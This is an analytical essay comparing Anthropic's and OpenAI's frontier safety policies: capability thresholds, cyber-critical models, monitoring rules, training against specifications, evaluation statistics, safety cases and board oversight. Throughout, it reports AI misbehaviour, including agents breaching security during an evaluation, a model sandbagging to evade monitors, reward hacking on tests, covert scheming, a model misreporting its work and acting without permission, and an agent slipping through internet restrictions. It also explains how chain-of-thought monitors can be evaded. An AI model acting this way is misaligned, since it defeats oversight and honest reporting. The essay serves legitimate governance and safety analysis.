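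Suppose the fastest pace Anthropic ever sustained without much help from AI was a ninefold gain a year. Research then gets harder, so people working alone would now manage only a threefold gain a year, while people with AI tools still manage ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because two years of threefold gains also come to ninefold (3 × 3). Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the overall pace is no faster than before. The pace would have to be double both the pace expected without AI and the old record. Under the policy's arithmetic, doubling the ninefold record means an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9).

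This fits the threshold's purpose, which Anthropic describes as capturing the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". If AI only offsets the growing difficulty of research, progress may continue at its old rate. The company would then depend heavily on its AI systems, but an outsider tracking only the overall pace would see nothing unusual.

Whether the 81-fold threshold has been met also depends heavily on measurement. A 40-fold gain in one year would fall short, since it equals only about 1.7 years of progress at the ninefold pace (9 raised to the power of 1.7 is roughly 40). But if researchers overestimated the gain in efficiency by a factor of two, it would look like an 80-fold gain and almost reach the threshold. They would also have to estimate how much of the speed-up came from automation. The historical record used for comparison must come from at least three generations of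 models made without significant AI contributions, a period that becomes more distant as AI is involved in more of the work.

Anthropic admits that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". When it activated ASL-3 in 2025, being unable to rule out a threshold was enough to trigger the stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. Doubt alone no longer triggers anything for this threshold, even though doubt is the most likely result when a threshold is so hard to measure.

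### "High" and "Critical" hacking ability

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do to real systems. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

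At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security measures would be sufficient. OpenAI had not specified these when it published version 2 of the policy in April 2025, and expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical.

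In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stronger security controls, while other work continued. OpenAI's policy called for extra safeguards on models "forecasted" to become Critical, but did not make clear whether a suspicion was enough to require a halt. Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, explicitly counted failing to rule out a threshold as crossing it.

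OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into Astra's training, making the score less informative, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had been disclosed between June and August 2026. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

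Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that let a web page run commands on the user's computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from all this that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Someone determined to avoid the designation could have objected that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, or that the tests did not cover "all severity levels". OpenAI's policy allows for a "holistic judgment", and the company used that discretion to reach the more demanding conclusion. The episode also shows why a fixed list of tests goes out of date, since a test on which the model scores 100% can't distinguish it from a more capable successor.

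OpenAI's judgment about Astra's safeguards is harder to assess. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the policy. By 1 September OpenAI had decided Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. So OpenAI was working out what a Critical model needed while it was preparing to release one.

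Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the published results. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. In a simulated test based on the July breach, with production safeguards off, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI's policy calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but OpenAI announced these results without saying what score would have been too low.

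The right score isn't obvious. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals, so this is not an estimate of the actual risk. But it shows that a refusal rate means little until someone states how many attempts an attacker gets and what the other filters catch.

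### Rules with a clock

OpenAI's operating rules of August 2026 came closer to checkable technical requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out which work OpenAI's staff must monitor and how quickly they must respond. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which check the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access.

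OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the work to continue, as it did in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

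These deadlines are much more exact than "sufficiently minimized", but they have gaps. OpenAI only "aims" to meet the first one. The clock starts only when monitoring detects something, so an undetected attack breaks no deadline. Even if everyone complies, suspicious activity could continue for about an hour before anyone has to stop it, which is a long time for software that can attack other computers.

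The monitoring depends partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited research showing that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real aims. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and that it could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. A team could therefore answer every alert on time and still miss the most important problem because the monitors did not detect it.

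Monitoring coverage matters as much as speed. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments of frontier models and frontier training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It did not monitor every training run or other use involving tools. The new rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, they cover all use that involves tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. It now also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

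OpenAI introduced the August rules while its April 2025 policy was still in force, and that policy was compatible with both the old coverage and the new. It required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", but the agents behind the July breach were taking part in an evaluation, which arguably isn't deployment. The policy didn't explicitly require engineers to monitor evaluations, where the breach began.

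The August rules appeared in a blog post, so OpenAI could change them without amending its safety policy. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is working on a framework to codify such practices, and it describes safety cases as an aspiration. Until it codifies them, its most precise requirements are outside the policy its leadership adopted to govern severe risks.

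### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests

Anthropic's first policy had more exact rules than its current one. It relied on evaluations specified in advance, which the board was to approve. Staff were to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, and to keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and the dangerous level. They were also to run new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that started at the edge of the buffer would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at its next test.

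In October 2024, version 2.0 dropped these rules. Anthropic would instead make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its record of changes, Anthropic explains that tests written in advance might miss new dangers or flag models well below the level that matters. It adds that its best tests were changing so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical, and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise number for the buffer.

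Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, did not warrant ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 of the policy turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation. If Anthropic was right, the original threshold would have caused false alarms, and the company would have spent money and staff time on protections the model didn't need.

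The change seems to have made measurement more accurate, but it also removed a safeguard that accuracy can't replace. When a board approves a test before anyone has seen the results, the company can't choose the test to suit the model. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged the evidence, then shared their decision with the board before going ahead. Everyone involved could be honest and still lean the same way on a series of small questions, such as whether to run one more experiment or how capable an attacker to assume.

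Outsiders lost even more when affirmative cases replaced published tests with pass marks. A journalist or regulator could tell from the test score alone that the company had to act. To judge an affirmative case, they need the full evidence, the expertise to assess it, and some agreement on what would make the case inadequate.

A developer could recover part of this by keeping a few fixed tests as tripwires. A model that crossed one would automatically need stronger safeguards, and a model that crossed none would still have to pass the broader judgment. Some tripwires would give false alarms, as Anthropic's old rule on self-copying did. The company would also have to update them as tests became outdated, which it could do publicly before testing the next model. OpenAI's indicative thresholds come close to this, since the company sets them in advance. But under its policy, a score above a threshold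 only informs the decision, and OpenAI does not promise to publish the thresholds.

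## Can policy be separated from implementation in a learned system?

Computer scientists have long tried to separate a system's rules from the machinery that carries them out, so that people can change or check the rules without rebuilding the machinery. Per Brinch Hansen's *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System* (1970) described an early version for a Danish computer, the RC 4000. Its core program could start, stop and connect other programs, but software on top of it controlled which programs ran and when. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra* (1975), by Levin, Cohen and colleagues, applied the idea to an operating system at Carnegie Mellon University. Hydra's kernel, the innermost and most trusted part of the system, shared out processor time, and ordinary programs outside the kernel set the priorities it used.

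The separation was incomplete even there. Consulting an outside program about every switch would have been too slow, so the kernel made the rapid decisions itself, within limits that the outside programs set. Still, anyone who wanted a different scheduling policy could write one without changing the kernel.

In *On the Buzzword "Security Policy"* (1991), Daniel Sterne pointed out that people used "policy" to mean two different things. An organisation's security policy is the laws, rules and practices by which it manages and protects its resources. An automated security policy is the restrictions that a computer enforces to support the organisation's policy. A frontier developer's safety policy is an organisational policy, and much of its force depends on how far engineers can turn it into restrictions that a computer enforces.

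Suppose a hospital decides that only payroll staff may see salaries. An administrator puts the salaries in one file and attaches a list of the accounts that may open it. Whenever a program tries to open the file, the operating system checks the program's account against the list and allows or refuses access. An auditor can read the list, try to open the file from an account that isn't on it, and inspect the code that does the check. If the hospital hires another payroll clerk, the administrator adds one line, and nobody else's access changes.

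This works because every request passes through the same check, which always gives a definite answer. But a clerk can open the file legitimately and read the salaries to a friend over the phone, which breaks the hospital's policy without breaking the machine's rule. The lookup itself may also fail because of a software bug, though an engineer can trace the bug to particular lines of code, correct them, and confirm that the request that used to succeed now fails.

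### What training changes

A developer shapes a language model's behaviour by adjusting its billions of weights until its outputs score well on the training material, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. The trained model therefore contains no list of forbidden requests for an auditor to read. If it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal comes from the same weights it uses to write poems and repair spreadsheets, so further training to strengthen the refusal may alter those other abilities.

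The developer's written rules are in its behaviour specification. Most of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model, including a "chain of command" for deciding between conflicting instructions, with OpenAI's commentary in separate blocks. It resembles the hospital's list, but editing it does not change a model that OpenAI has already trained. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the document also includes public commitments about the company's intentions in training and its limits on deployment. Staff can keep or break those commitments themselves, whatever the model has learned.

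Some filters read the rules each time they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, judge content against a policy written by whoever is using them, so editing the policy can change the results immediately. This usefully restores part of the separation between policy and implementation, but how the model reads the policy is still a product of training. It may apply a rule to a plain question and miss it when the same question appears inside a short story, unlike the hospital's lookup, which gives the same answer however the request is phrased.

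The hospital had to worry that its rule might not say what it meant. A developer that trains rules into a model has the same worry, and must also worry that the training signal may not match the written rules, that the model may not apply its training in new situations, and that good behaviour in tests may not continue in real use.

### From the text to the training signal

Training needs scores, so staff have to turn a written specification into examples and graders. The graders, which are often AI models themselves, reward some answers and penalise others. Where a grader departs from the specification, the model learns what the grader rewards. For instance, a model told to make a program pass its tests may edit the tests instead of fixing the program. If the grader rewards this, training encourages cheating even though the specification still forbids it. Researchers call this kind of cheating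 reward hacking.

OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines treat models exploiting their test environments as a routine hazard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends cleaning training data with both AI agents and manual review, and tuning graders to penalise such exploits. These steps should help with exploits that someone notices.

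A policy's text may also leave unclear how a grader should score a response. OpenAI's revision of the Model Spec in October 2026 organised it around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the Spec's examples, in which a user wants to compare job offers. The model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows that it is doing so and lets the user correct it. A grader can check that fairly easily. But as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the values often conflict, and many of the new examples have answers that every value would support. If a user wants help with something legal but risky, human agency favours helping, but minimising harm may not. Whoever builds the grader has to decide which value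 takes priority, and the model learns that decision rather than the published text.

Sometimes a company breaks its own rule about how to train its models. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community site, says OpenAI disclosed on 7 May 2026 that rewards in some training runs had accidentally depended on the model's chain of thought, which its policy ruled out. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models in the GPT-5 series. Developers avoid such rewards because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning useless for detecting bad intentions. OpenAI said it had found no clear sign of such damage and asked Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR to review its analysis.

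This failure was more like the hospital's problem than a problem of learned behaviour. The training software controls whether a grader receives the chain of thought, so engineers can block access and an auditor can check the block. OpenAI fixed the faulty reward paths and expanded its automated detection. In September it recommended that automated graders have no access to the reasoning.

### From training to new situations

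An access list determines what every account can access, including accounts created later, whereas a model has to extend what it learned to requests that nobody foresaw. Developers mostly find out how a model does this by testing it. According to CNA, OpenAI intended the October revision partly to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught models to consult and reason about a short set of written principles before acting. The principles were against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. They then ran the models through 26 kinds of test unlike the training material. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

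This improvement of about thirtyfold shows that written principles can influence behaviour well beyond the examples a model has seen. The result also shows why a policy can't treat training as enforcement. The hospital would have considered its operating system broken if it had opened the salary file for 0.4% of unauthorised requests.

Each new model also has to learn the rules afresh. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI's candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The candidate was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August and not again until 29 October, so the published text was the same when it released GPT-6 Astra in early September and rejected the successor at the end of that month.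 Training a new model under an unchanged specification can produce different behaviour, whereas copying an access list to a new computer normally reproduces the old decisions.

### From tests to real use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on difficult problems for long stretches. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had not captured. A model that works for hours has more chances to take an unwanted action, and its persistence makes it more likely to find a way around an obstacle. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions instead of single actions, then restored limited access. This was a sensible response, but the company learned what to test for by deploying the model to its own staff first.

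Better tests won't remove the problem if models can tell they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to judge which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The models were from the first half of 2025, and there is little reason to think their successors are worse at this.

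Schoen and colleagues found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and covert behaviour fell when the researchers increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it. Part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore be due to models suspecting a test. This wouldn't require deliberate deception, since tests of honesty tend to resemble one another and a model may have learned what sort of answer fits them. Either way, the measured rate is a poor guide to how models behave in situations that don't look like tests.

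OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set "blocking thresholds" for such recognition. A policy can state this kind of limit exactly. But researchers often detect recognition by reading the model's reasoning, so a model that stopped mentioning that it suspected a test could stay under the limit without becoming any easier to test.

### How closely models follow their specifications

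*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited developers against their own published specifications. Its software broke the specifications into more than 100 statements about behaviour, generated prompts to test each one, and gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers. It then had each developer's own model judge whether the answers complied. This standard is lenient in one respect, since a company's models ought at least to satisfy the company's rules when its own model is the judge. The audit still found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

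A judge that shares the tested model's blind spots will pass answers that a person would fail, and an overly strict judge may find violations where a person would see none. The prompts were written to probe particular statements, so the result does not measure the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared how twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to scenarios that made them trade one legitimate principle against another. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Scenarios with high disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to produce frequent violations of the Model Spec by OpenAI's models. The AI models used to judge compliance agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation, which suggests that the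 specification is partly at fault. Training can't ensure that a model complies with a requirement when capable readers disagree about what it means.

Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced. More recently, in October 2026, OpenAI conceded that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec. The company said it was exploring new training methods to help models learn the values as well as the specific principles. It didn't give a rate of compliance, so readers can't tell how large the gap is or whether it is shrinking.

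A model's departures from its specification don't in themselves breach a safety policy, but safety policies still rely on learned behaviour. When a company counts refusals among its safeguards against misuse, or good alignment as a reason to let staff use a model widely, a gap between the model's specification and its behaviour is also a gap in the safeguard.

### What a clean test record proves

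Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests of a model and sees no failures. If the model fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests.)

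If people use the model 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 10,000. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the company would need about 30 million such tests.

Even this calculation favors the company, because its assumptions rarely hold. Testers often write a few scenarios and use software to vary them. If the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and the model treats all rewordings of a scenario alike, the company has only 30 independent observations. The upper bound is then about 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

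The tests must also represent real use. Attackers search for requests that work and share them, so their requests aren't a random sample. Ordinary users change their habits too, as they did when chatbots became agents that run for hours. And the grader has to catch every failure, because if it misses half of them, the upper bound doubles.

Test recognition weakens the test evidence most. If the model recognised 2,700 of the 3,000 tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only the other 300 would be evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about 1%, or 100,000 failures a day. If the model recognised all of them, the clean record would be compatible with any failure rate in ordinary use.

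These figures count failures but don't measure how serious they are. 10,000 failures a day might be tolerable for a rule about tone, but even one might be too many for a rule about nerve agents. Other safeguards will catch some failures before they cause harm, and a company can test those too. But tests of safeguards have the same statistical limits as tests of models, and one clever technique may defeat several safeguards at once.

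### What a policy can dictate

A company has much firmer control over what surrounds the model than over what the model tends to do. The table separates the measures a policy can require, which engineers or managers can carry out and check, from the related results the company can only aim for.

| Subject | What a policy can dictate | What it can only aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Training systems have no connection to the live internet | The model won't look for a way out |
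| Permissions | An agent can't delete files or spend money without a person's approval | The model asks for approval only when the action is sensible |
| Model weights | No employee can copy them alone | Nobody with access will want to steal them |
| Release | No model goes out without named people signing | The people signing judge the risk correctly |
| Monitoring | Monitors run on every task that uses tools | The monitors catch every dangerous action |

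OpenAI relied mainly on direct controls after the July breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored code execution in a narrower, more secure form and examined each workload before letting it resume. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when no one needs them, and removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

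In November, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach. It now places its models in restricted environments on virtual machines, inside a network perimeter that cuts the cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then try to break out.

Direct controls can fail too. In September an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The rule was clear but its implementation was faulty, which could also have happened at the hospital. Such a fault is usually easier to repair than a bad disposition, because engineers can find the open route, close it and test it again. But the model being contained is now good at finding routes that engineers overlooked, so a test in which last month's model found no way out is weak evidence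 that the controls will contain next month's.

A more basic limit is that a model with no access to anything is not much use. A customer's coding assistant, for example, needs files and tools, and often the internet. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, while alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access in deployment. The direct controls are therefore strictest in research, and the company has to trust the model's dispositions most after it has sold access to the public. Even if a policy specified everything it could, the company would still have to justify that trust some other way.

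### The safety case as an alternative to fixed rules

Many people who accept all this conclude that a policy should require a safety case for each system instead of trying to specify rules for the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early account of how this would work. A safety case has objectives, such as a maximum level of risk; arguments that the system meets them; evidence for those arguments; and a scope, the conditions under which the case holds. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker.

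The system is presumed unsafe until the company makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The company could cite compliance with its safety policy as part of that argument, but it would also have to explain why compliance keeps the risk acceptable and why the policy's thresholds are in the right place. Companies rarely have to justify their published safety policies in this way.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective is that the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. The objective is precise, but by the shortcut above, confirming it from experience alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer must therefore rely almost entirely on argument to show that the model meets it.

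Their sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't cause such a disaster even if it tried. The argument therefore doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompting and tools, and for a certain amount of further training. Once developments exceed these margins, the developer must write a new case.

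But a developer can make an inability argument only while its models are weak, so it couldn't use one to justify releasing a model as good at hacking as Astra. It would have to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The second argument depends on the model's learned dispositions, which tests measure poorly. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

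Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), engineers who specialise in safety cases, argue instead in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In aerospace or nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly wait until the model is finished, then argue that it is safe because testers couldn't find anything wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with how aircraft engines are made safe. Engineers do test engines by firing birds into them, but they consider an engine safe because of decisions made throughout its development, with testing as only one step.

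This is a serious problem for the AI versions, because their justification rests on the record of safety cases in other industries. If developers don't adopt the techniques those industries use, that record isn't evidence of whether the approach will work for AI. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Even in other industries, the record is limited. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics in those industries have said they create false assurance.

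Carrying the case through a model's whole life would have a practical advantage for a company policy, because it would draw attention to choices that people make directly, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data or rejecting a design that performs better but whose reasoning is hidden. Auditors can check whether the company made those choices. The aircraft comparison is weaker on another point. Engineers have well-tested theories that connect a turbine blade's shape and material to the chance that it breaks, but no comparable theory connects training data to the chance that a model deceives its user. Evidence of careful development therefore shows that the company took care, but not how much risk remains.

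Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases depend on arguments that fit the context and change with the system. They may well be right about safety engineering, but this flexibility makes it harder to bind a company, since a company that can always revise its argument can usually find one that permits the release.

### Who judges the argument?

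In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Most AI safety cases concern release decisions. Under the proposal, companies would make the safety argument earlier, as Feakins and colleagues would want, but the proposal doesn't cover deployment. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI was already applying the guidelines internally and expected to keep changing them.

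The proposal has some safeguards against approving training runs without proper scrutiny. After the training team writes its safety case, a member of another team looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for a run is held accountable for its safety case in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the claims in the case.

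Everyone with a veto is an OpenAI executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, but the guidelines as described don't give it a veto over a run. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one layer of management. He again objects to relying on lists of named risks, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

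A veto also establishes who can reject a case, but not what should lead them to reject it. On this point, the strongest parts of OpenAI's proposal are the most mechanical. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on a case if a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate that case. Someone could check these conditions afterwards from the records, which OpenAI wants to store in a form that nobody can alter. By contrast, two honest executives could disagree over whether the same argument about a model's dispositions was convincing without either of them breaking a rule.

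Developers could narrow that disagreement by stating claims that a single discovery would refute. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research comes close to this. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the claim that none had occurred. If the policy specified beforehand that such an attempt voids the case, the training team couldn't respond by adding a paragraph about why the attempt was minor. In his main complaint about the September guidelines, thezvi argues that an attempt should count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up.

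Altman and Brockman have since proposed the same burden of proof for the whole industry. A company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate whenever its models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits.

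## Who inside the company can stop a model, and what can the board do?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, a few executives decide whether the argument for a model's safety is good enough. Other employees write or criticise the argument, and each company has directors who could overturn the executives' decision. The table shows who does what under each company's policies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
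| Writes the assessment | Staff experts | Staff who test the model and its safeguards |
| Reviews it | Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Hears about the decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
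| Can overrule it | Board | Board; the committee can also halt a release |
| Approves changes to the policy | Board, after consulting the Trust | Leadership, with review by the committee |

### Two executives decide at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report explains whether its models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. Anthropic promises to tell the board and the Trust "promptly" afterwards and to pass on the internal criticism. Under the May 2025 policy, the two executives told the board before going ahead. A director who disagrees may now have to ask colleagues to reverse a decision, which is harder than asking the executives to wait, especially once customers are using the model.

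Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with each release. For releases between reports, the policy relies mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve "relevant" decisions about development and deployment. If staff start using a risky internal model between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This review may make people more careful next time, but it comes too late to stop that model.

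The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it, makes sure it has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. That is a lot of power for one person who also approves releases. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's revised prospectus lists him with about 242 million shares. A founder can probably say no to the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee could, but he also stands to make a great deal of money if the company succeeds. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

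The executives can't decide alone if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk (the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the danger). Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. This check is sensible, because any company in a race can make that argument. But the executives have a lot of influence over whether the argument plays a "major role" in a report. They could avoid needing anyone else's approval by basing the case on Anthropic's own safeguards and mentioning competitors only in passing.

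### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company intends there to be five of them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also made regular briefings for the trustees mandatory. The Trust can also declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the report. If the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, that declaration forces an outside review.

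None of these powers stops a model. The Trust's strongest power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the filing gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who wanted to block a release would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act. This could work against a chief executive who ignored the policy for a year, but it would probably be too slow to block a release planned for the same week.

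*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the company's board had seven seats in October 2026. Common shareholders had elected Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Preferred shareholders had elected one director. The Trust had the other four seats but had left one vacant, so if its three directors disagreed with the other three, Amodei could break the tie. The Trust could restore its majority by filling the vacancy.

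Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders will direct those votes. Four founders could therefore outvote all public shareholders combined on these matters. This would let them resist investors who want the company to give safety either less or more priority.

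It is less clear how well the Trust is protected from the founders. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders will receive a special class of stock with voting rights on certain limited matters.

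### OpenAI's advisers and its committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The chief executive appoints the group's members and, under an appendix to the policy, makes or delegates the final decision on whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The group's influence therefore depends heavily on how the chief executive treats its advice. Written recommendations are harder to ignore, because the Safety and Security Committee can demand to see them and the board can reverse the decision.

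OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the separate document on its legal duties, also requires staff to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. Directors can later ask about these specific reasons and conditions. For models sold in Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees severe risks. OpenAI presents important changes to this framework to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", whereas Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its safety policy.

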